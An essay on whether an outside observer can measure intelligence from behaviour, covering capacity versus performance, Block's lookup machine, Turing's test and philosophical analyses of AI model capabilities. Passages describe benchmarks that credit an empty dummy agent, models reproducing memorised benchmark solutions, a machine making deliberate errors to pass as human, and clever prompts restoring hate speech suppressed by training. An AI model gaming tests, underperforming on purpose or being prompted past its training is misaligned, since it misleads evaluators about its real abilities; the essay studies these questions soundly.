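# Can an outside observer measure intelligence that shows only in behaviour?

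## The argument that an observer sees only appearance

Intelligence, in psychologists' broad sense of the word, is a general capacity to reason, plan, solve problems and learn. People ascribe it to one another, to some animals and now to computer programs, even when these are asleep or switched off. Nobody observes it the way one observes height. Teachers, employers, psychologists and the engineers who test AI systems all rely on what someone or something has done, such as giving an answer, making a move in a game or finishing a piece of work. Philosophers have long asked whether such evidence can ever amount to a measurement of the intelligence behind it, and the question has practical importance wherever anyone sets a test.

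An examinee who writes nothing in a two-hour mathematics exam may know no mathematics, or she may know all of it and be ill, frightened or unwilling to write. The examiner sees a blank sheet and gives the same mark in either case. Her *performance* is what she did in those two hours. Her *capacity* (people who test AI models usually say "capability") is what she could have done under suitable conditions, whether or not she ever does it. If she can do mathematics and the examiner concludes from the blank sheet that she cannot, the examiner has made an error of *missed capacity*. The opposite error is *false credit*, which means inferring a capacity from a performance that came about in another way. The examiner makes this error if another examinee hands in a perfect paper using answers bought the night before, and the examiner concludes that this examinee can do the mathematics.

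A test of behaviour can also wrongly give credit to an agent that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this in τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) in which an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, handles requests from airline customers. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. A dummy agent that returned only empty responses, and so could not even look up a ticket, got credit for refusing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, against 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

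The general argument behind these cases has five steps:

1. Intelligence is an inner capacity, distinct from its exercise.
2. It shows only in actions and their results.
3. An outside observer has only these actions and results.
4. The same actions and results can come from different capacities.
5. So the observer measures an appearance of intelligence, and not intelligence.

The blank sheet makes step 1 plausible, though philosophers disagree about what an unused capacity consists in. Step 3 describes an examiner fairly well, but it is less accurate for a neuroscientist or for an engineer who can inspect the inside of the machine. The bought answers are enough to support step 4. A more extreme example is Ned Block's lookup machine, an imaginary program that can carry on any conversation by finding stored replies, without working anything out. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup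 Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, remarks that almost everyone who hears of the machine agrees with Block that it has no intelligence, but argues that they agree too quickly.

### A strong and a weak conclusion

Step 5 has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, an observer can record only appearances, so measuring intelligence is impossible. On the weak reading, every measurement of intelligence infers capacity from performance, and sometimes overestimates or underestimates it.

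Steps 1 to 4 support only the weak reading. The strong reading needs a further premise, something like "nobody can measure what shows only through its effects". That premise would rule out much of physics, including the measurement of an electron's charge, which nobody observes directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes a widely accepted reply to scepticism about other people's minds, which is that we may believe in their mental states for the same reason a scientific realist believes in electrons, because they best explain what we observe. An older version of the entry separately points out that a lack of direct knowledge does not imply a lack of knowledge.

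A defender of the strong conclusion might answer that minds are a special case, because checking is impossible in principle. The philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that even telepathy would not help, because if I came to have your experience, it would then be mine, and I would still not have observed yours. This is a serious point about feelings, but it seems much weaker for intelligence, because people have no very privileged view of their own intelligence either. A student who wonders whether she can prove a theorem finds out by trying, and her examiner would find out the same way. A different worry is how to check an instrument against a quantity that nobody can reach without an instrument. Early thermometers raised the same problem, but it is a practical difficulty, and people built thermometers despite it.

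Step 4 also establishes less than it seems to. It shows only that different capacities can produce the same result, not how likely each was to produce it. Suppose a test has ten questions with four options each. Someone who knows the subject well enough to get each question right 95% of the time will score ten out of ten in about 60% of attempts, while someone guessing at random will do so about once in a million. A perfect score therefore favours knowledge over guessing by a factor of more than 600,000. But it doesn't help an observer tell knowledge from cheating with a copy of the answer key. If anything, it slightly favours cheating, since someone copying the key never makes a mistake, and a hundred more questions from the same key would not help. So what a performance reveals depends on which rival explanations are being considered, and on whether the observer can find questions on which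 they would lead to different answers.

### Is a test score a lower bound?

Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras (2022), in *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence*, give a version of the argument but waver between the strong conclusion and the weak one. Their main concern is consciousness, and they want a measure of intelligence in order to argue that the two are independent. They treat intelligence as a latent variable, which nobody can observe directly and which has to be inferred from noisy observations. A person who takes an IQ test may be nervous, shy or unwilling to score high, and the test contains only a few of the problems she could solve. They conclude that a score is only a lower bound on true intelligence, which "cannot be measured in practice". The journal version, *Can Computational Intelligence Model Phenomenal Consciousness?* (Garrido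 Merchán and Lumbreras, 2023), keeps the lower bound but omits that remark from the corresponding passage.

The idea of a lower bound is natural. Someone who lifts 100 kilograms can lift at least 100 kilograms, and perhaps more. But this relies on the weights being real. Let C be the number of questions on a test that lie within an examinee's capacity. She fails m of them all the same, because of nerves, illness or a badly written question. She also passes f questions that lie outside her capacity, by luck, by copying or from a store of ready answers. Her score is then

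R = C − m + f.

Here m counts the questions on which the test misses a capacity the test-taker has, and f counts those on which it gives false credit. The score is a lower bound on C only if f is no larger than m, and an observer who sees only R cannot tell whether it is. A few lucky guesses can make f larger than m, so to rely on the bound the observer needs some independent reason to think that f is zero or close to it. Every cause of misleading scores that Garrido Merchán and Lumbreras list for individual test-takers (mood, shyness, unwillingness) adds to m. They list no comparable causes for f, which is odd because they also call the IQ score a noisy estimate, and noise ordinarily raises scores as well as lowering them.

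Their more general measure has a problem of its own. They start from a formula that adds up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ runs over the environments, V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, and K is the complexity of μ, roughly the length of the shortest program that generates it. They argue that everyone's true score is approximately 0, because there are infinitely many possible problems and any entity would fail at infinitely many of them, and that any practical score above zero is "just a lower bound". These claims cannot both be right on one scale, because a positive number cannot be a lower bound on zero. The formula also does not imply that everyone scores approximately 0. The factor 2^(−K) falls so steeply with complexity that, if rewards are kept within a fixed limit, an agent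 that does well in a handful of the simplest environments already earns a noticeable share of the total possible score.

The argument establishes only that a person can solve at least as many problems as she really solves on a test. The same does not hold for proportions, because a test may happen to contain only the kinds of problems she is good at, and she would then solve a larger share of the test than of problems in general.

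For AI systems, both m and f are too large to ignore. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives figures for both, from a benchmark of 500 real bugs in public Python software. A model proposes a repair, which is then checked with tests the model never sees. Engineers audited 138 of the problems, those that the OpenAI model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a specific implementation detail. In one case the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name failed and the benchmark missed the capacity behind it. OpenAI also had one of its models probe three others, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs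 that they had seen the problems in training. All three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, and the Google model did so from a task's identification code alone.

The two errors interact. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning recalled the software version that introduced it. A programmer working honestly from the description would probably fail that problem, while a model that remembers the software's later history can pass it. No single correction, up or down, can therefore fix the scores. OpenAI stopped reporting them and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken.

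Zhu and colleagues state that in a sound test, an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the capability the task is meant to measure. A test that breaks this condition can miss a capability the agent has or credit it with one it lacks. Seven of the ten popular benchmarks they assessed had flaws of this kind. Grading can also go wrong when the task itself is sound. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, they found that an agent could score 100% without completing any of the work, so that score does not establish even a minimum level of programming ability.

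### Turing's test and other people's minds

Turing (1950) gave the best-known defence of judging intelligence by behaviour. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* proposes replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead him. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

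As McDermott notes, Turing offered success in the imitation game as a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, do it very differently from a human, and lose the game. He also expected a good player to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because fast and faultless answers would reveal that it was a machine. One of the sample answers in his paper gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, which is 100 too low. An examiner who judged such a machine by its sums would underestimate its ability at arithmetic.

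Turing also answered an objection close to step 5. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it really felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. People instead adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" and judge by what they see and hear. So anyone who draws the strong conclusion about machines must also draw it about other people.

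Turing also suggested using the oral examination, which examiners already use to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet why it compares the beloved to a summer's day and not a spring day. The candidate replies that "spring" would not scan, so the examiner tries "winter" and keeps going. Because each question depends on the last answer, a candidate who has only memorised the sonnet, or even a commentary on it, soon runs out of answers. This keeps f down without requiring the examiner to look inside the candidate.

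Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, answers that Turing's comparison with other people treats two very different bodies of evidence as one. When a person reports pain, the listener also knows that the speaker has a similar nervous system, grew up learning what pain is by feeling it, shares the same evolutionary history, and has a body that can be hurt in the way described. With a machine, this further evidence is missing, and the inference rests on behaviour alone. John Stuart Mill reasoned similarly in 1865. His first ground for crediting others with minds, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that "they have bodies like me", and his second was their outward behaviour.

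Konigsberg is right about the asymmetry, but his example is pain, and intelligence works a little differently. Shared biology gives good reason to think that another person has a mind at all. It doesn't help an examiner decide which of two classmates is the better mathematician, since both have the same sort of brain and may have had the same schooling. It does help the examiner reduce the rival explanations in step 4, because human memory has familiar limits. A programmer who repairs 400 of those 500 bugs has almost certainly not memorised 400 repairs, so her score is strong evidence that she can program. The same score is weaker evidence for a language model trained on public code, which may have stored many of the repairs.

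A machine's behaviour may still be evidence of intelligence. The electron style of reasoning does not depend on likeness to the observer, which its defenders consider an advantage because it can support belief in the minds of species that behave, think and feel differently from us. Examiners of machines also usually know more than Konigsberg's contrast suggests. When GPT-5.2 solved those 31 almost impossible problems, OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen some of the material in training, then probed its own and other companies' models to find out how widespread this exposure was.

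## What it is to have a capacity that is not being used

Step 1 of the argument claims both that a mind can have a capacity without exercising it and that this capacity is something inner, which lies behind what the mind does. Almost everyone now accepts the first claim. Philosophers still dispute the second, and the conclusion that an observer sees only appearance depends mostly on it.

The Megarians, a school of Greek philosophers, denied that capacities can go unused. They held that a thing can act only while it is acting, so a man who is not building cannot build. We know their view mainly from Aristotle, who opposed it in the fourth century BC. If they were right, missed capacity could never occur, because anyone who fails to do something would be unable to do it at that moment. The examinee with the blank sheet would have been unable to solve the problems she left unanswered.

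In *Metaphysics* IX.3, Aristotle argues against the Megarian view that a thing has a capacity only while using it. A builder acquires his skill by learning and loses it by forgetting, through some accident or with the passage of time. On the Megarian view, he would lose it whenever he put down his tools and regain it when he picked them up, without forgetting or relearning anything. People would also go blind several times a day, whenever they shut their eyes. And nothing could change, since a standing man, for example, would be unable to sit down.

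These replies seem decisive against the Megarian view, but a weaker version of it is more sensible. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that "he can" sometimes means that a person has an ability, sometimes that he has an opportunity, and sometimes both. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, illustrates the difference with Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben still has the ability to swim, but he cannot save the child. Perhaps a Megarian meant only that a man who is not building lacks something he needs in order to build right now, even if it is only the wish to build. That would be close to the truth, but an examiner usually wants to know about the kind of ability Ben keeps while he is tied up.

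In *On the Soul* II.5, Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which someone can be a knower. Any human being is a knower in the first sense, because human beings can learn. Someone who has learnt grammar is a knower in the second sense, because she can use her knowledge whenever she wishes, if nothing outside her prevents it. Someone who is recognising a particular letter A is a knower in the third sense, because she is using what she knows. A rough way to tell an unused capacity from a mere ability to learn is to ask whether the person would need to be taught. Someone who has never studied grammar would need teaching before she could recognise the letter as a grammarian does, while a grammarian who is thinking about something else needs only the wish and the opportunity.

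### Is there anything behind the performance?

Gilbert Ryle attacked the idea of a hidden inner capacity in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his view, someone who plays chess intelligently is doing one thing, and her moves are her mind at work rather than clues to a second, hidden activity. A clown who trips on purpose may fall exactly as a clumsy man does, but the audience applauds the fall it sees, not a private performance in the clown's head.

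Ryle knew that a single performance is weak evidence of intelligence. A drunkard playing chess may happen to make the move that ruins his opponent's plan, but spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he could not explain this one. They look beyond the single move, but only to more behaviour, including what he would do in other positions. Ryle treated an intelligent capacity as a complicated disposition that, unlike a reflex, shows in many kinds of performance.

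If he was right, step 5 of the argument fails, because a performance would be a sample of the intelligence and not just an appearance of it, as a spoonful of soup is a sample of the soup. A small or badly chosen sample could still mislead an observer, but only by being unrepresentative.

Ryle's account does little to explain why people have the capacities they have. Ryle denied that having a disposition means being in any particular state, as Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). On Ryle's view, brittleness is merely the fact that a glass breaks easily, and does not cause the glass to break. But Aristotle's builder still has his skill after a night's sleep, while his neighbour, who slept just as soundly, still lacks it. It is natural to suppose that something in the builder lasted through the night and explains the difference.

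In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) defend a view similar to Ryle's. They argue that a system should count as intelligent strictly because of its responses to inputs. Their model is black-box testing in engineering, in which a tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without seeing how the device works. This definition is fairer to unfamiliar minds because nobody could dismiss a machine's success on the grounds that humans don't think that way.

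But their formula does not fit this aim very well. Leaving out some of the weights, it has the form

I = K + P/t + L.

K is how closely the system's internal model of the world matches the real world. P is how close its chosen actions bring that model to its goal state, t is the time it takes to choose them, and L covers improvement with experience. K and P both depend on the internal model, which a black-box tester cannot see. Sritriratanarak and Garcia insist that a wrong prediction is a failure of knowledge and not of reasoning, but from outside, good reasoning from false beliefs can look just like bad reasoning from true ones. They acknowledge that they have not described how to measure the terms. Their theory is still about inner capacities, even though their rule, which may be sensible, allows testers to use only outward evidence.

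Dividing by t can also rank a bad plan above a perfect one. In their formula, closeness is 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance from the goal, so a perfect plan scores 1 and a plan that misses by nine units scores 0.1. If the perfect plan takes twenty seconds and the bad one takes one second, P/t is 0.05 for the perfect plan and 0.1 for the bad one.

### Dispositions, capacities and perfect actors

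Block separates a disposition from a capacity by the kind of conditional statement that describes each. For a disposition, the conditional mentions only an input and an output:

if input i occurs, the system emits output o.

For a capacity, it also mentions an internal state:

if the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, the system emits output o.

Someone paralysed by the poison curare may follow a conversation and think of excellent replies, but she cannot speak or move. She has no disposition to answer questions, because she would not respond to anything she was asked. She still has the capacity, because if her muscles worked and she heard the question, she would answer it. Someone who feigns stupidity to avoid extra work is in a similar position, but a belief or a wish has to change instead of her muscles. She would give a good answer if she came to think that doing so was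 in her interest.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an extreme case, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but never show it. They do not wince, cry out or complain, and their self-control is so firm that they have no disposition to do so. Putnam used them against behaviourism, the view that to be in a mental state is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. If the spartans are possible, someone can be in pain without any of the usual dispositions.

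Moving from dispositions to capacities does not rescue the behaviourist about pain. Perhaps the spartans would wince if they wanted to, but so would anyone else, including people who are in no pain at all. For intelligence the move works much better. Block considers the proposal that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The paralysed thinker and the woman who feigns stupidity both have that capacity, so neither is a counterexample. Nor does it matter that what people are disposed to do depends on their other beliefs and desires, which is a standard objection to behaviourism. Those beliefs and desires can stop a person from answering sensibly without removing her capacity to do so. (Block goes on to reject the proposal for a different reason, since his lookup machine has the capacity too.)

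Block admits that his account is sketchy about which internal states the conditional may include. Without a restriction, everyone would count as having every capacity. I would answer fluently in Finnish if my brain were in the state of a Finn's brain, but it doesn't follow that I can speak Finnish. Aristotle's distinction suggests a restriction. The conditional may include working muscles, wakefulness and the wish to answer, because these allow a person to use a capacity she already has. It cannot include the knowledge itself, because it would then describe someone who has already learned Finnish. This restriction is clear enough in the cases of curare and Finnish, but it will be harder to apply to a machine that an engineer can alter a little at a time.

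In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's lasting knowledge of her language, from performance, her use of it in actual situations. He made competence the main subject of his theory. Tired and distracted speakers lose track of long sentences and make slips they would correct if they noticed them, so Chomsky inferred that a record of what people say is an imperfect guide to what they know. Competence is more than a capacity in Block's sense. Block's conditional specifies what a system would do in a given state, while Chomsky wanted to describe the knowledge that explains why it would do it.

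The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). He argued that a machine and a human can give different answers even when they know similar things, because the test limits them in different ways. Testing both under the same conditions can therefore be unfair. For instance, a timed quiz on a keyboard handicaps a slow typist but not a computer program.

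### What a model would do if it tried

The paralysed thinker, the grammarian at lunch and the woman feigning stupidity would all succeed if they tried and nothing prevented them. Philosophers have often defined ability in this way. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that, in the sense of "can" that matters to free will, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she chose to. Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying, since people do many things without first choosing to.

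Harding and Sharadin adapted this tradition to AI models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). On their analysis, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of suitable questions whenever it "tries". A model tries to add, in their sense, when adding explains its output better than guessing, repeating a remembered answer or anything else it might be doing. This use of the word doesn't assume that a model has a will or intentions.

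One proposed behavioural test checks whether a model is trying to do a task by changing the question. Suppose that a user asks a language model for 23 + 34, and it answers 57. If it was trying to add, a relevant change, such as replacing 23 with 24, should change the answer, and an irrelevant change, such as writing "plus" instead of "+", should not. The correct answer would not be evidence that the model can add if the user had first told it to answer 57 to everything, or had instead asked for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happened to produce 57. In the first case, replacing 23 with 24 would make no difference. In the second, rewording the question would probably change the answer.

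The test does not require the model to be right. A wrong sum, for example, counts against the model only if it was trying to add.

Harding and Sharadin then distinguish the model from its circumstances. They identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. These determine a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. They treat everything else as background, including the wording of the prompt, the procedure for choosing a token from the scores and any filter on what the user sees. They compare this background to the lighting in a room where a man called Kevin is being tested on whether he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The lighting affects how well he does but is not part of him.

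An evaluator may vary these conditions and look for those under which each model does best, even if they differ between models. This avoids a difficulty that Kittle raises for accounts that define a general ability by success in "normal" conditions. In his example, Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while she listens to heavy metal, and Marty only while he listens to classical music. Each can do it, but no single set of conditions suits both, and neither kind of music is obviously the normal one.

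With this much freedom, an evaluator could write the right answer into every prompt, and a model that merely repeated it would get full marks. Harding and Sharadin reply that such a model is not trying to do the task. They are correct, but the evaluator has to apply their test carefully. If her software works out the sum and inserts the answer automatically, replacing 23 with 24 changes the inserted answer from 57 to 58, and the model will seem to be adding. To avoid this, she has to change the question without changing the inserted answer.

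A claim about a product on sale covers a narrower range of conditions, because the developer has fixed most of them and customers can usually vary only what they type. Suppose a perfect filter blocks every harmful answer a model produces. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the ability as deployed. Philosophers say the filter *masks* the ability, as thick bubble wrap masks your ability to break a vase.

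### Agents that cannot try

A more serious objection goes back to Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer in the 1960s. Suppose Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets. If he tried to take one from the bowl in front of him, he would succeed, but his aversion prevents him from trying. The conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to conclude that he can take one.

An obvious repair is to add that Larry must be able to try, but Kittle argues that this makes the definition circular. In most versions, trying is acting, described without saying whether the action succeeds. So to ask whether Larry can try is to ask whether he can act, which is what the definition was meant to explain. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2017) aim to avoid this problem by requiring an action that is "practically available", meaning roughly one that the person could reasonably decide on. Kittle replies that Larry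 may not know about his phobia, so he could reasonably decide to take a red sweet and still be unable to try.

Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case for models. Developers often train a model on human judgements of its answers, for example to stop it producing hate speech. Harding and Sharadin think this ordinarily leaves the ability in place and makes the model less likely to try, which is why a clever prompt can bring the hate speech back. If the training worked perfectly and no prompt could bring it back, we would probably want to say that the ability was gone, even though it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. For such cases they suggest borrowing the idea of an available action, and they measure availability by the probability that the model will produce text that counts as the action.

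This seems to avoid the circularity that Kittle objected to in Mandelkern and colleagues' account, since a probability is not another ability. But it makes whether the model can do something depend partly on how likely the model is to do it, and talk of trying was meant to keep those two questions apart. I doubt that there is a principled answer to how small the probability must become before the ability is gone, and an outside observer will in any case find it hard to tell a model that cannot do something from one that will not.

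*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) adopts Harding and Sharadin's demand that evaluators state exactly which model they tested and under which background conditions, but the main elements of its framework do not include a check on whether the model was trying. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", which is close to Ryle's view. Its subject is awareness, defined as a system's abilities to take in, store and use information in pursuit of a goal. It contrasts this with a "transient" view, on which awareness is a state that a system enters at a particular moment. The transient view distantly resembles the Megarian position, although someone could hold it without denying that unused capacities exist.

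### A model that multiplies only on paper

A language model might get 5 out of 100 three-digit multiplications right when it has to reply with the answer alone, and 95 right when the prompt tells it to write out its working. For 487 × 639, it would write 292,200, 14,610 and 4,383, then add them to reach 311,193. Suppose it had no further training between the two tests. Can it multiply three-digit numbers?

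A Megarian would say that the model can multiply while it is getting a product right, but not a minute later when it is idle. Aristotle would point out that asking the model to write out its working taught it nothing about multiplication, so it seems to have had the knowledge all along, like a builder who picks up his tools again. If the prompt had explained long multiplication from scratch, the model would look more like a pupil.

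Ryle would regard the written working as the multiplying itself, not as a sign of some hidden multiplication. To rule out luck, he would want more evidence, such as whether the model can handle zeros and find a mistake in someone else's working. He would have less to say about why the model fails without writing out the steps. A black-box tester can record its scores with and without the steps, but whether it counts as able to multiply depends on whether the task includes giving the answer alone. Sritriratanarak and Garcia's formula, which divides by time, could give quick wrong answers higher scores than slow correct ones.

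The two prompts are different inputs, so the model is disposed to fail on one and succeed on the other, and we don't need Block's notion of a capacity to describe this. We would need it if no prompt worked and the model multiplied correctly only after an engineer changed something inside it, as one might replace a blown fuse.

Harding and Sharadin answer yes, because the model reliably succeeds under some conditions. In their view, asking for written steps affects how likely a model is to succeed when it tries, but not whether it tries. Their behavioural test doesn't fit this example well, though. Suppose that, without steps, the model's 95 wrong answers change whenever the evaluator rewords the question, while its 5 right answers stay the same. The wrong answers then fail the test for trying, so the procedure discards them. Only the five right answers still count as attempts, so the model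 seems to multiply perfectly well without writing anything down. Harding and Sharadin warn that results are less reliable when the evaluator has discarded many outputs, and they suggest looking at the model's internal states then. The evaluator should at least report how many outputs she discarded.

The written steps may be where most of the multiplication happens, because a standard language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token and then reads what it has written as part of its next input. A person without pencil and paper can still start on the same procedure in her head, even if she loses track of the numbers. Treating the ban on written steps as a similar limit on performance, in Chomsky's sense, may therefore credit the model with too much competence. If the written steps do carry most of the multiplication, the competence present in both tests is only the ability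 to work out small products, keep the columns straight and add. An evaluator can test this by changing 14,610 to 14,710 before the model reaches the sum. If the final answer rises by exactly 100, to 311,293, the model was working from the written numbers.

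## Intelligent behaviour without intelligence

Ned Block designed his lookup machine to rule out one reply to step 4 of the argument. The reply is that different capacities can produce the same behaviour in a single test, but not under every possible line of questioning. The examinee who bought her answers, for example, is easy to catch by asking her to explain one of them or by setting a second paper. Block's machine would respond sensibly to every possible remark, including remarks nobody happened to make, and yet have no intelligence.

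### Block's argument

Block first removes the human judge from Turing's test, because people are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If a user mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody has managed to define a "sensible" reply without relying on a judge's opinion. His argument then goes like this:

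1. Suppose that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.
2. A machine could have this capacity merely by searching a list of stored conversations.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So conversational intelligence is not just this capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

Premise 2 relies on the fact that people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A team of programmers with unlimited time could list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine keeps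 only the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block thinks the same method could in principle control a robot, since a robot's senses could also register only finitely many inputs in a given time.

Premise 3 is a judgement about what such a machine does. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list, so the wit is hers. Block compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. But that person has to hear the question, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. The machine therefore has its own capacity to reply, unlike the radio, which is why it is a counterexample to the definition.

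An opponent could accuse Block of changing the meaning of "intelligent" by considering how the machine works inside. He answers with a chess story that the philosopher Georges Rey told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board. Anyone who watched only one board would think Jones was a genius, but would change their mind after learning his method. So people already accept that good performance can mislead when it merely reflects someone else's intelligence.

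The story supports Block's claim about the ordinary meaning of the word, but Jones is much easier to expose than the lookup machine. The two grandmasters are really playing each other, so if Jones loses to one he beats the other, and he always scores one point out of two. A suspicious opponent could expose him by making him play a single game. The lookup machine has no such weakness within its hour, because Block stipulates that its list covers everything.

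Block considers the machine unintelligent because its information processing is so elementary, not strictly because it echoes its programmers. He says in a footnote that an identical machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo. He admits he cannot say much about the "richness" it lacks, which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. But he doesn't require all intelligent beings to work as humans do. If Martians conversed, traded and wrote scientific papers as people do, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent merely because their minds used different methods.

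### Could the table exist?

Block did the arithmetic himself. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred. This gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations. Physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10⁸⁰. Block also describes a more economical machine that stores only one reply to each remark, arranged in a branching tree. Only the judge's fifty sentences then vary, which reduces the figure to about 10⁷⁵⁰ on the same assumptions.

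McDermott allows the judge longer messages, of up to 500 characters and mostly in common words. He estimates that there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages, and that a tree for fifty exchanges would have about 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰ branching points. (Multiplying out his own figures gives more like 10¹⁸'³⁵⁰, though the difference hardly matters here.)

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, turned the question round and asked how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He assumed that English speech carries about five bits of information per word, at 200 words a minute, or about 16.7 bits a second. A table that can hold N bits then lasts for roughly

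t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

Shieber assumed an unrealistically generous storage density of one bit per Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A table of this density that filled the universe would cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. Making its radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds, because every extra second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Because the machine must also fetch its reply in time and no signal travels faster than light, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. At a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, which is closer to real technology, a table with a radius of one mile would cover 5.6 seconds. His summary, *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), gives the limit as "no more than a few seconds".

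Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were offering an account of what intelligence is, and such an account has to be right about imaginary cases as well as real ones. This seems correct. Defining water as the clear liquid in lakes and rivers would be wrong even if every lake and river contained only water, because a lake could contain some other clear liquid.

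Block also suggests, more riskily, that a practical version might be possible. Most people's conversation is far from perfect, so a smaller table combined with some of ELIZA's tricks might match it. McDermott replies that nobody has shown how a few tricks could greatly reduce a number like 10¹⁷'⁵⁰⁰. A program that did shrink the table enough would have to handle grammar, meaning and changes of topic, and it would no longer be obviously trivial.

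### A definition and a piece of evidence

To measure intelligence, an observer needs intelligent behaviour to be good evidence of it in the actual world, even if it doesn't guarantee intelligence in every logically possible world. Doctors reasonably rely on thermometers, although a reading doesn't guarantee the temperature because the thermometer may be faulty.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, grants that Block's lookup machine is conceptually possible, so passing a Turing test cannot logically prove intelligence. Monkeys hitting keys at random would also have a tiny chance of passing. But he argues that passing can amount to statistical proof, given some very weak assumptions about what can physically exist. The idea comes from computer science, where a questioner can sometimes become as confident of a claim as she likes, though never certain, by asking enough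 unpredictable questions. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument defeats the test.

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence be amended to the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answered that accepting this amendment would concede his main point, because it puts a condition on the machine's internal workings. He was right about the definition, but an observer can check this condition without opening the machine. If a machine the size of a wardrobe talks sensibly for an hour about whatever strangers bring up, and nobody is feeding it replies, it cannot be searching a list of all possible conversations.

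This rules out only one mechanism. Block mentions others that the argument from size would not rule out, such as a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the movement of every particle in her body. He thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too, but had little space to argue for it. This case is less convincing, because the calculation would reproduce everything that happens in her brain when she thinks. Shieber reports that Block told him in 2002 that this part of the paper went too far.

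### Would the table be unintelligent?

Two replies to Block deny that his machine, whatever its size, shows what he says it does. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes, so he thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism.

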